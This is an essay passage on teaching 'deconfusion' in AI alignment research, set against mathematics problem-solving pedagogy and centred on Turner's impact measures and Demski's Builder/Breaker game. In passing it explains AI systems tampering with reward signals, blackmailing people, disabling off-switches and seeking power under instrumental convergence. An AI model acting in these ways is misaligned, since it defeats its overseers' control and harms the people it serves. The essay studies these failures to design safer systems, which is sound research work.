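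Problem-posing exercises give students practice in one part of formulation, noticing the assumptions in a question. "What if not" is a direct way to practice this, as is Crespo and Sinclair's discussion of what makes a problem good. The exercises give much less practice in changing the concepts themselves. Lakatos's dialogue and the footprint task are better precedents for that, but the evidence for them comes from a historical reconstruction and a few close observations of students rather than from trials.

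They also depend on having something to check against. The pupils in the dialogue could count the edges of a picture frame, and the seventh graders could measure a classmate. Someone who asks what it means for a system to reason about the real world also has examples, such as the Go program and the hunter-gatherer, but has nothing to count or measure. Two people who look at the same example may disagree about whether it is a counterexample.

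## How deconfusion is done and taught in alignment research

The alignment researchers Adam Shimi, Abram Demski and Alex Turner have each described how they try to make progress on questions they find confusing. They posted their methods on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work. Like Pólya, they relied on their own experience and ran no trials.

### Handles, languages and translations

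Shimi lists some signs of confusion. One is using a word in different senses at different points in an argument. Another is a suspicion that the usual vocabulary doesn't suit the topic. He suggests collecting examples of the idea before trying to define it, and describes three things a researcher can then build:

- A handle explains the confusing idea in terms of clearer ones. It can be a formula, a verbal definition or just a list of examples, as long as people can use it and criticize it.
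- A language is a set of more basic concepts. Researchers need one when they keep finding that the parts for a handle are missing.
- A translation links the idea to a field that people already understand better. It can be anything from a loose analogy to an exact mathematical equivalence.

Cantor's definition of size is a good handle, although the example isn't Shimi's. Two collections are equally large if their members can be paired off with none left over. The definition relies only on pairing, which is easy to understand. It answers the question Soares had at age ten about eight plus infinity. If eight people join the front of an endless line, everyone else moves back eight places, and there is exactly one person for each whole number, as before.

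Shimi's scheme describes what a researcher should end up with, but gives less help with getting there. After talking to Soares, Shimi agreed that the scheme hadn't yet made deconfusion any easier. He hoped to produce something like a textbook, but said he was far from having one.

### Formalizing too early

Shimi, who trained in theoretical computer science, warns people with similar backgrounds that their unease with vague discussion can tempt them to write down an equation and start proving things about it without checking that it fits the idea they cared about. He made this mistake himself with goal-directedness, the question of what it means for a system to pursue a goal, and another researcher, John Wentworth, pointed it out.

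Shimi offers several remedies. A researcher can imagine that the definition has turned out to be wrong and look for where it fails. He tried this on his own work by looking for cases where his definition could barely distinguish a goal from its opposite. The students who wrote 6*S* = *P* needed this kind of monitoring, because it doesn't depend on first noticing a sign of trouble. Another remedy, which he learned from Scott Garrabrant, is to put off the mathematics until the idea has settled. A researcher can also build several simple models that contradict one another, which makes it obvious that none of them is the final answer.

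Wentworth advises defining an idea for one particular use, then for others, and only then looking for a common definition. He thinks this usually takes at least three uses, and compares it to triangulating a point on a map.

Shimi also thinks mathematicians bring the wrong standards to this work, because a definition can be inelegant and use only undergraduate mathematics as long as it captures the idea. But he advises philosophers and social scientists to build more mathematical models than they are used to.

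One reader objected that even a premature formula can be useful, because trying to write one tests whether you understand an idea as well as you think. Shimi agreed that it should be possible to write a fully clarified concept as a mathematical model or a program, but added that many uses don't require going that far.

### Builder and Breaker

*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (Demski, 2022) adapts a method from a report on getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. One person, the Builder, proposes a plan for avoiding an AI catastrophe and argues that it would work. The other, the Breaker, looks for counterexamples. The exchange resembles Lakatos's classroom, except that the participants attack plans and safety arguments rather than definitions.

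The Builder has to state every assumption, keep the assumptions few and plausible, and reason soundly from them to a meaningful guarantee. The Breaker can respond either by showing that an assumption is doubtful or by describing a case that satisfies all the assumptions and still ends badly.

Suppose the Builder plans to train a system by rewarding good behavior. The Breaker replies that a system that cared only about the reward signal would behave equally well in training and earn the same rewards as the system the Builder wants, but might later tamper with the signal. Demski says newcomers often mistake such objections for predictions, but the Breaker only has to show that the plan doesn't rule out the bad case. The Builder then adds an assumption or changes the plan.

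Researchers define words when the same ones keep causing problems. Demski's examples include "agent," "values" and "optimization." The game therefore gives researchers a reason to choose one term over another, which the courses in problem posing mostly did not.

A commenter worried that the game leads people to treat speculative dangers as settled and rule out one approach after another, until they are exploring a small and contorted set of solutions. For instance, if developers reward a system for approaching diamonds, it may come to value either the diamonds or the reward. Experiments might show which, but a Breaker's objection could persuade people to abandon this simple approach before anyone runs them. The reply was that the Builder can make this argument, and that players who get stuck should return to plans they had dismissed. Schoenfeld's students who multiplied out four factors needed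 similar advice, since their messy approach would have worked.

### Relaxing the problem

The closest of these methods to Pólya's advice comes from Turner (2020), in *Problem relaxation as a tactic*. Turner thinks aspiring alignment researchers often give up because they try to satisfy every constraint at once. He recommends these steps:

1. Find the simplest version of the problem that is still confusing.
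2. Make many simplifying assumptions, but keep part of the difficulty.
3. Solve the version that remains.

His model is Claude Shannon's early work on chess, which described a perfect player that would need unlimited computing power. Such a program is useless in practice, but someone who can't describe one even in principle doesn't yet understand what playing chess well involves.

Pólya did much the same when he dropped the requirement that one corner of the square lie on the triangle. The solver still has to get back to the original problem. One of Turner's readers described the skill as alternating between asking whether we could solve the problem if we made an assumption and asking whether we can make that assumption.

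Turner warns that relaxation works badly when a problem isn't well posed, and gives free will as an example. This is a serious limitation for deconfusion, which mostly deals with badly posed questions. Yet Turner credits relaxation with his best-known result, a definition of "impact," even though the question of what impact means was also badly posed.

### Impact as a change in the world

The question arose because an AI system can do what its designers asked and still cause a lot of damage along the way. A robot told to carry a box across a room may break a vase in the shortest path. Designers can't list everything the robot should leave alone, so some researchers hoped to define impact in general and penalize it.

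Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare the world in which somebody switches the AI on with the world in which nobody does. The AI maximizes

*U* = *u* − *μR*

where *u* measures success at the task, *R* measures impact and *μ* sets how much impact matters. To define *R*, they imagine describing the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. *R* is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values. The hope is that an AI couldn't take over the world without disturbing some of them.

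Armstrong and Levinstein recognized that almost anything an AI does changes the future. In one of their examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because he had apricots rather than biscuits, and Alice wins by that one vote. They don't want to count the breakfast as high impact, since any number of trivial things could have swung the election, so they consider only changes that someone could have predicted.

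That doesn't settle which predictable changes matter. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the host Daniel Filan contrasted ordinary disturbances of next year's weather with a hurricane that somebody deliberately steers into a major city. Both change the weather, but people care much more about the hurricane. The DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna replied that a useful measure of impact probably can't be independent of human values.

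Armstrong and Levinstein had also suggested something closer to the eventual answer, which was to take a large set of different goals and check that switching on the AI makes little difference to how well any of them is likely to be achieved. The later definition differs in that it concerns what an agent could still bring about rather than what will happen.

### From states to options

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) separated two choices that any side-effect penalty involves: what to compare the current state with, and how to measure the difference.

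Comparing with the state at the start, which seems the natural choice, gives the agent a reason to prevent all change. In a simulated sushi restaurant, it takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it. If designers compare instead with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt has a reason to put it back afterwards, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoids both problems, provided the comparison also includes delayed effects.

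Earlier work on safe exploration measured the difference by asking whether the agent could get back to the comparison state. This correctly penalizes breaking a vase, which can't be undone. But an agent that has broken one vase already gets the maximum penalty, so it has no reason to spare any others.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore measured how many states the agent can no longer reach. Suppose a room holds three vases, each whole or broken. All eight combinations are reachable while every vase is whole. Breaking one vase leaves four combinations reachable, so the penalty is 1/2. Breaking two vases leaves two combinations and a penalty of 3/4, and breaking all three leaves one combination and a penalty of 7/8.

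This measure, relative reachability, distinguishes one broken vase from several. But it counts every combination equally, which gives odd results when there are many vases. With 100 vases, the penalty is still 1/2 for breaking one and just under 1 for breaking all of them. Few people would consider the second outcome only twice as bad.

### Turner's hour at the whiteboard

Turner was working on the same problem in 2018. He had earlier connected impact with changes in what objects are, as when a vase becomes a heap of shards. By that spring, he had persuaded himself that no clean definition of impact was possible. If an AI takes responsibility for every broken vase, it will try to stop people from breaking theirs, but if it takes responsibility only for what is technically its own fault, it can blackmail people into breaking vases.

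That summer he went to a library determined either to solve the problem or to understand why he couldn't. At the whiteboard, he realized that he didn't know what impact was. He spent about an hour there trying out assumptions. Assuming unlimited computing power didn't help. Then he asked whether he could measure impact if he had a complete description of what humans want. He decided that, given such a description, something would have a negative impact on people if it reduced how well they could still do by that standard.

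Nobody has such a description, so he had to drop the assumption again. His answer was to penalize any change in the agent's ability to achieve a whole range of goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define the penalty for an action *a* in a state *s* as

∑ᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

Here ∅ means doing nothing, and *Q*ᵢ is the best score the agent can expect on goal *i* after acting. The method is called attainable utility preservation, and it relies on different goals having a lot in common. For example, breaking a factory's expensive equipment makes it harder to manufacture many kinds of product. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals may therefore also preserve its ability to pursue the goal its designers should have given it.

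For the room with three vases, suppose there are three goals, each to keep a particular vase whole. If the average goal counts for 1 when it is fully attainable, the measures compare like this:

| Vases broken | Return to the comparison state | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 7/8 | 1 |

With 100 vases and 100 such goals, the penalty is 1/100 for breaking one vase and 1 for breaking all of them. But these values depend on the choice of goals. If there were one goal for reaching each combination of vases, the penalties would be the same as under relative reachability, which is a special case of the new measure.

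Turner used several of the strategies from earlier sections. He rejected his early ideas with counterexamples, found a new one by relaxing a condition, and changed the question he was asking. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), he says he had mistakenly asked which things are impactful, then replaced that with the easier question of how much two states of the world differ. Scrambling stars that nobody can ever reach would change the universe enormously but wouldn't matter to anyone. It was better to ask why people think of things as impactful.

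Turner's account makes the discovery look neater than it was. He admits in a footnote that he "whitewashed" his reasoning for the reader's convenience. At first the equation confused him, and he spent weeks trying to break it before he began to understand why it worked. Shimi warns about finding a formula before understanding it, but Turner also followed Shimi's remedy by looking hard for failures. In his story of the whiteboard, Turner also leaves out earlier work by Krakovna and colleagues, who write that his measure builds on the first version of their paper.

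### How well the definition held up

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, where an agent could, for instance, push a crate irretrievably into a corner. They generated the extra goals at random, and as few as five were enough to avoid side effects. They divided the penalty by the total the agent could attain by doing nothing, then multiplied it by a number *λ*, which sets how cautious the agent is. Finishing the task ends the episode and with it the chance to pursue any other goal, so the penalty for finishing is exactly *λ*. The reward for finishing is 1, which leaves 1 − *λ*, so the agent never finishes if *λ* is more than 1.

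The simplest version failed a test in which the agent shuts down unless it disables an off-switch within two steps. If the agent does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so the formula gives almost no difference between disabling the switch now and waiting. When the only extra goal is to stay on, the penalty at Turner and colleagues' settings is 1. It would be 250 if the formula compared disabling the switch with being shut down. They propose comparing what happens if the agent goes on doing nothing for several steps.

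Readers of *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* found deeper difficulties. One imagined people who want ghosts to be happy. An AI could protect what these people expect to achieve by deceiving them, but it isn't clear what protecting what they can really achieve would mean, since there are no ghosts. Turner replied that the formula wasn't good enough to be an AI's explicit objective, because related ideas about agents were still confused. The formula also measures the agent's ability to achieve goals, whereas the relaxed problem was about people's. Turner had explained more clearly what impact is, but he had not removed every assumption that made the problem easy.

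### Exercises, mentors and closed rooms

LessWrong has little written instruction in deconfusion. Its index *Deconfusion* lists about three dozen posts. Most are attempts to clear up particular topics, such as power-seeking, and only a few are about method.

In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Turner gives readers three minutes to test the claim that impact is closely related to changes in what objects are. They have to find at least two cases where this rule disagrees with their intuition. Turner's answers include losing your keys, being locked in a room and failing a crucial exam. The exercise is good practice in finding counterexamples, but readers already know that the rule is wrong, just as pupils in a textbook section on patterns already know what to look for.

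The exercise in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* is much more open. Readers play both builder and breaker, with the goal of preventing an AI catastrophe, until they have a vague but plausible plan in ordinary English. They then list the terms they would have to define before they could judge the plan, try to define them, and note any other concepts they need to clarify first. This gives them practice in formulating questions but no way to tell a good definition from a bad one, so a beginner would probably need a mentor to get much out of the exercise.

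Newcomers can get some mentoring through MATS, a program that pairs them with established researchers, where Turner has been a supervisor since early 2023. One project from his group, gradient routing, trains a neural network so that a chosen ability ends up in a known part of the network, where developers can remove that ability. Turner presents this as work he is especially excited about, so it shows what some participants achieved with his help, but not how a typical participant did. The project is also more experimental than the theory MIRI had in mind.

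MIRI tried changing the conditions in which researchers work. Its 2018 update says that researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely at retreats where they had promised not to share what anyone said. One reason was that they no longer had to worry that an idea might help someone build dangerous AI. Another was that they could develop new concepts without constantly translating them into language that others already used.

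Secrecy makes teaching harder because newcomers can't watch the work being done, which is partly how a tailor's apprentice learns. In the comments on Bensinger (2018), *On MIRI's new research directions*, Donald Hobson said that future researchers prepare by reading a group's existing work, and suggested publishing even rough notes when they are safe. Turner, then a student, agreed that it would be frustrating to spend a dissertation rediscovering what MIRI already knew.

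Funders have also had to judge this skill. In *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, Turner quotes Oliver Habryka, who recommended a grant for Turner's work. Habryka endorsed the way Turner did research but doubted that impact measures would solve the central problems of alignment. He evidently believed he could recognize good research habits without agreeing about the topic, but one evaluator's judgment can't show how reliable such assessments are.

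None of these accounts compares people who had the training with similar people who did not, or tests whether anyone became better at clearing up an unfamiliar question.

### Is the research useful?

Even if deconfusion can be taught, it may not make AI safer. Much of the debate is about MIRI's work on agent foundations, which tries to explain what it means to reason and act well, including for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) finds that defenders of this work make claims of very different strength. Some say only that it is of some use. Others say that nobody can align advanced AI while people remain so confused about minds and agents, though the theory that resolves this confusion may be imprecise. More ambitious defenders hope for a theory precise enough to build a safe system from scratch, or even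 to predict how any system will behave.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues that an imprecise theory won't help enough because too many steps separate it from a working system. Each step adds an assumption that could fail. If five assumptions each had an independent 80% chance of holding, all five would hold only about a third of the time. Daniel Dewey doubted that even precise theories would be usable. He pointed to AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent, which doesn't seem to have been applicable to real AI systems. Wei Dai suggested that the research might do harm by helping people build more capable AI, and gave this as a reason he stopped working on decision theory.

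Defenders compare alignment without such research to planning a moon landing without calculus or Newton's physics. Demski doesn't think there is a true definition of rationality to find, but he considers safety work fairly hopeless while people are still so confused. Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, expects the useful part of a result to be a simple core that takes about three paragraphs to explain. This partly answers Dewey, since engineers can use an idea without ever applying the full theory.

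The argument continues in the comments on *What just happened*, a retrospective on the alignment field. One early contributor to agent foundations calls it "only" an extremely fun area of mathematics and philosophy, and sees little connection with the AI systems companies are now developing. Another commenter suspects that intelligence is too complicated to have theories like those of physics. Someone replies that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin, and that a subject nobody understands yet looks much like one that really is messy. This is a good reason not to rule out such a theory, but Newton and Darwin succeeded, and the person replying accepts that some fields have never produced anything comparable.

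Turner's definition of impact has had a mixed record. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the post that introduced it, offered a "closed-form solution to low impact." In October 2024, Turner wrote that the work had not yet mattered for advanced AI. By then, the example of a robot that breaks vases to finish sooner seemed quaint to him, because a robot running on a language model would probably understand what its owner wanted. He thought the method might still one day help get AI agents to check with people before doing anything drastic.

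Other researchers have since adapted it for supervising AI systems. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the comparison between acting and doing nothing, but replaces the attainable scores with arbitrary scoring functions. It also adjusts *λ* while the system runs, which gives a mathematical guarantee on how often bad outcomes occur in the long run. The idea it takes from Turner can be explained in a paragraph, much as Yudkowsky expected of useful results.

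## What the mathematics evidence predicts for a course in deconfusion

Suppose an institute ran a four-month course for newcomers to alignment theory, with written tips, practice questions and a mentor. There are no trials of such a course, but the evidence from mathematics supports five predictions about it. The predictions rest on findings that Schoenfeld and others argued for in mathematics. Extending those findings to deconfusion is an inference, except where an alignment researcher has made the same point.

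### Students will seldom use a list of tips unprompted

Newcomers who read a list of tips, such as "relax the problem" or "look for counterexamples," will probably understand it, agree with it and then work much as before. In the 1979 experiment, one trained student ignored the list in front of her until a timed reminder came. Schoenfeld concluded that students who master a technique may still not use it. Their old habits had worked fairly well for years, and he thought it naive to expect 20 practice problems to change those habits.

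Those students at least knew that their short list was meant to help with the test, while a newcomer with an open question has no such assurance. Newcomers may be more motivated because they chose to work on alignment, but Schoenfeld's students were volunteers too.

Turner also thinks readers would forget a plain instruction within five minutes, so in *Problem relaxation as a tactic* he tells two long stories about his own research. The difficulty isn't limited to beginners, since he admits that he tends to relax problems too slowly, although all his favorite research ideas came from doing it.

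This is the safest of the five predictions. The experiment was tiny, but earlier studies of transfer were disappointing too, and an open question makes transfer harder. Readers' praise for a list of tips is weak evidence that it works, since mathematicians praised Pólya's book for decades while students got little from it. A better test would be to record newcomers thinking aloud about a new question and count how many try one of the tips before anyone reminds them.

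### Specific versions with cues will get more use

Students will probably use a tip more often if the teacher splits it into specific versions and gives a cue for when to use each one. In mathematics, students learned to try small values when they saw an *n*, while the broad label "subgoals" produced no clear benefit. Someone first had to work out the specific versions from problems with known solutions.

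"Relax the problem" is a good tip to split, because alignment researchers have used it in at least five ways:

- Assume unlimited computing power. The cue is that you couldn't write the program even if it could run forever.
- Assume that somebody hands you a missing piece of information. The cue is that every attempt stalls on the same unknown.
- Seal the system off from its surroundings. The cue is that the system is part of what it has to reason about.
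- Shrink the world. The cue is that you believe a general claim about agents but can't say why it holds.
- Ask for a weaker guarantee. The cue is that nobody can define a word in the goal, but you know roughly what you want to avoid.

The moves come from the researchers' own work. The grouping and most of the cues are a reconstruction, and nobody has tested them.

*Unbounded analysis*, an article on the Alignment Forum, uses chess to illustrate the assumption of unlimited computing power. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. Shannon's program of 1950 would search every possible line of play to the end. Under this assumption, the way to test an idea is to try writing the program. A philosopher might write at length about the "ideal goodness" of a move, and even give it a symbol, but be unable to write the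 line of code that calculates it. Logical induction is an example from alignment theory of an algorithm that is far too slow to be useful but is still a definite procedure.

Turner's work on impact is an example of assuming missing information, since he imagined having a complete description of what humans want.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, receives observations and a reward, sends out actions, and has no other contact with its environment. A short program can describe such an agent if computing power is unlimited, and this description let researchers say exactly, for the first time, how an agent's aims could differ from ours. But assuming that the agent is separate from its environment leaves out agents whose actions could damage them, for example by dropping an anvil on their own heads.

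Turner was trying to understand instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to call for the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources. He had got nowhere with the general case, so he drew small environments with a few possible moves. To see how this can help, suppose an agent can go left, where only one outcome is possible, or right, where it can choose among three. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favorite, it will go right three times out of four. In an environment this small, it is easy to see why most goals favor keeping options open.

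Demski recommends quantilizers as an example of a weaker guarantee. A quantilizer considers the actions that some trusted source, such as a cautious person, might take, and picks at random from, say, the top-scoring 10% instead of always choosing the best-scoring action. No action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was for the trusted source. If that source would cause a catastrophe once in a million times, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 100,000. This holds whatever "catastrophe" means, so nobody has to define it precisely.

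Students also need to know which constraint to drop, and the available advice conflicts. *Relaxation-Based Search, From Everyday Life To Unfamiliar Territory* gives the example of booking a flight without planning how to get to the airport, which suggests dropping constraints that you expect to satisfy easily later. *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* similarly warns against setting the hard parts aside, for instance by leaving them to a future AI. But Turner temporarily assumed away something extremely hard, and doing so helped him see what impact was. To choose between these approaches, a student would have to know whether she was making a plan or trying to understand a concept, which is the kind of further choice that Lesh warned about.

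A student simplifying a problem can also remove the part that was confusing. The tiling agents problem is how an agent could build a successor that keeps its goals. The interesting part is that the agent has to trust something whose actions it can't predict in detail. That part disappears if we assume the agent can simulate the successor exactly and check what it will do, which also requires the agent to be larger than its successor. According to *Unbounded analysis*, one warning sign of this mistake is that the resulting paper is too easy to write. The remedy is to turn whatever got lost into a new requirement. Researchers therefore required the agent to approve a successor without knowing its exact actions, and gave it unlimited time to prove theorems about the successor instead. This version was still hard, so they hadn't removed all the difficulty. Soares reported in 2018 that he had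 stumbled on a solution to the original problem while working mainly on something else.

A student can see an *n* on the page, but she has to judge whether her last three attempts stalled on the same unknown. These cues will therefore probably help less than the best ones in mathematics. Students are fairly likely to use the five versions more than the bare tip, but it is much less certain that they would reach better formulations.

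### A mentor's questions will work, but slowly

Students should become less likely to spend the whole course on their first formulation if a mentor keeps asking them what they are doing, why, and how it will help. In Schoenfeld's course, the share of attempts in which students stubbornly stuck to their first approach fell from about 60% to under 20%, but he needed most of a semester and asked the questions in person while students worked. Some newcomers to alignment can get similar attention. For example, the mentoring program MATS lists a stream led by Demski, whose approach is mainly deconfusion.

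The difference in timescale is a bigger obstacle. The attempts Schoenfeld recorded lasted about 20 minutes, so his students could make many in a term. If a newcomer spends three weeks on each formulation, a 15-week term has room for only five, and the habit could take a year or more to form at that rate. Short exercises might speed this up. Builder/Breaker is a good candidate because a student can propose a plan and hear a serious objection within an hour.

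The question "How does it help you?" is also harder to answer in alignment. A step in a proof helps if it leads towards the conclusion, but a definition of impact or agency helps only if it fits into a larger plan for making AI safe. Demski points out that no agreed plan combines the usual sub-problems, so a person who solves one can't be confident the solution will be useful. He recommends spending some time on the whole problem before choosing a part. One commenter adds that nobody has managed to divide alignment into even two parts that people could work on separately. Students may therefore be able to answer only with a rough plan, and a mentor has to decide how rough is acceptable.

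This prediction has little support beyond Schoenfeld's own recordings. He mentions education researcher Megan Franke's remark that, of the classroom factors she had examined, the time students spent explaining their ideas seemed to have the strongest effect on learning. The three questions do make students explain themselves, but Franke was talking about classrooms in general.

Students might also learn to give up on good ideas. Turner was right not to drop his equation for impact when it confused him. A course that counted abandoned formulations as successes would reward students for dropping good ones too. It would be better to ask whether students can say what they would do with a result and what would make them change course. The evidence moderately supports expecting improvement, but gives hardly any basis for saying how many months it would take.

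### Knowledge will limit what strategies can do

Strategies will do little for students who lack the relevant mathematics or don't know what others have tried. Experts rely on a large store of familiar patterns in both mathematics and chess. Schoenfeld adds that chess players at the limit of their ability also do a lot of strategic thinking, so knowledge doesn't make strategies unnecessary.

Some of the best examples of relaxing a problem depended on knowledge. According to *Unbounded analysis*, the most obvious reason Shannon could imagine a chess program and Poe could not is that Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others had worked out the nature of computation in the meantime. Turner's small environments helped because they reminded him of a paper his advisor had assigned for an exam. The paper described how to analyze an environment by the futures available in it instead of by the agent's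 possible policies. He then built a theory on this idea, which he couldn't have done with only the advice to relax the problem.

Knowledge can also mislead. Schoenfeld includes false beliefs in what a solver knows, such as the idea that a triangle's medians meet at the center of its inscribed circle, because the solver will use those too. People also classify problems quickly. In a 1977 study by Hinsley, Hayes and Simon, one person heard only the words "a river steamer" and correctly expected a problem about traveling upstream and downstream. Quick classification helps with textbook problems, but a newcomer to alignment who classifies a confusion that fast may only retrieve somebody's old answer. Turner describes discouraged newcomers who can only match alignment to solutions others have proposed.

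The prediction that knowledge matters is therefore nearly as safe as the one about tips. Deciding what the course should teach is harder. A geometry teacher knows which theorems a problem needs, but we may not know which field helps with a new confusion until somebody resolves it. Past attempts are easier to choose as course material. For example, a student who knows why exact simulation failed for tiling agents is less likely to propose it again.

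### Students who expect quick answers will stop too early

Students who think that good questions have quick and certain answers will probably give up early or accept the first definition that sounds right. The high school students in Schoenfeld's survey thought that about 12 minutes was long enough to decide a problem was impossible. Turner spent an hour at the whiteboard before he had his idea about impact, and half a year building the theory that explained much of instrumental convergence. Researchers worked on tiling agents entirely on paper for about nine years.

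Newcomers to alignment are older than those students, and some have done research before. But Schoenfeld considered his course partly remedial even for Berkeley students, because most of them didn't see mathematics as something they could make sense of. Turner's account of newcomers who give up is weak support, since he says it is only his best guess and he hasn't surveyed any. People who hold these beliefs are likely to stop early, but nobody knows how many newcomers hold them. A questionnaire at the start of a course could help find out.

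The first week of Schoenfeld's course suggests a way to change such beliefs. His students put the numbers 1 to 9 in a 3 × 3 grid so that every row, column and diagonal has the same sum. They solve this easily, but he keeps asking questions about it, such as whether they could use other whole numbers to make every line add up to 87, or to 88.

Call the common sum *S* and the number in the center *c*. The two diagonals, the middle row and the middle column add up to 4*S*. Together they cover the center four times and every other cell once. All nine cells add up to 3*S*, so

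4*S* = 3*S* + 3*c*

and therefore *S* = 3*c*. A sum of 87 requires 29 in the center, and adding 24 to every number in the original square produces one. A sum of 88 is impossible, because 88 isn't divisible by 3.

A course in deconfusion could treat a student's first definition the same way, by asking which cases it gets wrong and what else it implies. But persistence isn't always right, and a mentor may not know whether an open question is worth another month of work.

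### Where the comparison with mathematics is weakest

A mathematics teacher usually knows a solution, students can check a finished proof, and there are many practice problems for each strategy. People who teach deconfusion have far fewer known solutions, ways to check an answer, and practice problems.

A mentor who doesn't know the solution will find cues the hardest thing to teach. Schoenfeld could choose problems that suited a strategy because he knew how to solve them. With an open question, nobody can say whether a student missed the right cue or there was none to notice. This considerably weakens the prediction about specific versions. It matters less for the three questions, which a mentor can ask without knowing the solution, though the replies are harder to judge. It doesn't weaken the prediction that students will ignore a list of tips, and may even strengthen it.

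The lack of proofs makes it harder to expect better results from any kind of teaching, because students can't learn from mistakes that nobody detects. But students can check some definitions without a proof. Schoenfeld describes a geometry course that Harold Fawcett taught in Ohio in the 1930s, in which students had to define "adjacent angles" themselves:

- They first proposed angles that share a side. But two neighboring corners of a square share a side, and they aren't adjacent angles.
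- Then they tried angles that share a vertex, but two such angles can have a gap between them.
- Requiring both a common side and a common vertex still allowed one angle to lie inside the other.

The class finally agreed on a correct definition. Its method worked because everyone could see which pictures should count, but alignment researchers often disagree about which examples should count under a concept.

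Builder/Breaker provides a partial substitute. A good counterexample rules out many similar plans at once, and Demski takes it as a sign of progress when the Breaker can find only small technical faults. Soares explains that MIRI's newer research in 2018 also included building software to test researchers' intuitions. These checks can expose bad ideas, but unlike a proof, they can't show that an idea is right.

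The shortage of practice problems mainly affects the teaching of cues. In the 1979 experiment, four practice problems were enough to teach the strategy for whole-number parameters but not the strategy of setting subgoals, for which Schoenfeld suggested seven or eight. With eight problems for each of the five ways to relax a problem, a course would need 40 confusions that somebody has already resolved.

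### Practicing on confusions that others have resolved

The history of mathematics and science could provide such a collection. Soares mentions several suitable cases, including the development of calculus, the slow acceptance of complex numbers and Cauchy's overhaul of analysis, though he doesn't propose using them for exercises.

One question from before Cauchy's time is what this series adds up to:

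1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …

The series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … gives 0 if the terms are grouped as (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + …, and 1 if they are grouped as 1 − (1 − 1) − (1 − 1) − …. If the sum is *s*, then everything after the first term is −*s*, so *s* = 1 − *s* and the answer seems to be 1/2. Mathematicians in the early 1700s argued about this. A better question is what it means to add up infinitely many numbers. Under Cauchy's definition, the sum is the number that the running totals approach. The running totals here are 1, 0, 1, 0, …, so there is no sum. If the sum is instead defined as the number that the averages of the running totals approach, it is 1/2. Students would have to notice that the original question was badly posed, and the teacher could then compare their formulations with definitions that are known to work.

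The closest thing to a trial of this idea is *Solve Thinking Physics*, by the LessWrong writer Raemon. It uses a textbook of physics puzzles to practice reasoning about confusing problems. One puzzle is what happens to the hole in a piece of iron when the iron gets hot. The hole grows, because an iron disk that fills it would expand too and still fit. Readers think alone for 20 minutes, discuss the puzzle with a partner for 20 more, and spend another 20 reflecting on what they learned about thinking. Before looking at the answer, they write down how likely they think each option is.

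In *Feedbackloop-first Rationality*, Raemon reports years of practicing thinking without becoming "overwhelmingly obviously better" at it. After two weeks with the physics puzzles, Raemon felt significantly better at them but got one of the last five wrong, having aimed for 95% accuracy. Five questions are too few to tell whether Raemon had reached that target. Someone with 95% accuracy would still miss at least one in five about 23% of the time, and someone with 80% accuracy would get all five right about a third of the time. The puzzles are also multiple choice, so the textbook has already formulated the question. They may still help with beliefs. One reader felt entitled to start on the puzzles straight away, but felt the need to wait for a gatekeeper's permission before starting AI safety research.

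Hindsight seriously weakens all such exercises. Anyone who has taken calculus will say at once that the series has no sum, without being puzzled. One person who tried the physics puzzles already knew that ice melting in a brimful bath doesn't make it overflow. Students who don't already know a resolution may still find it obvious once they see it. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes and diagrams about electricity and magnetism, and Soares notes that James Clerk Maxwell's theory fits into three lines. A student who reads those three lines may not see why Faraday needed so many pages.

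It may help to start with the old mistake instead of the modern answer. One reader who commented on *Solve Thinking Physics* doesn't count a puzzle as solved until he can say why the tempting wrong answers fail. This can be difficult even with hindsight. *Paradigms for computation* compares early logicians' picture of computation with the modern one and finds it hard to identify where the logicians first went wrong. Students could look for the mistake in Poe's essay. Poe was right that a machine can't know its opponent's next move in advance, but the machine needs only a rule for replying to whatever move the opponent makes. Teachers could also choose cases from fields their students don't know, leave out the modern terms, and have students write their own formulation before they see the accepted one.

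None of this removes another advantage that students have with historical cases. They know that the confusion has a resolution, because otherwise it wouldn't be in the course. Someone working on an open question doesn't know whether a better concept exists, or whether the question is worth asking.
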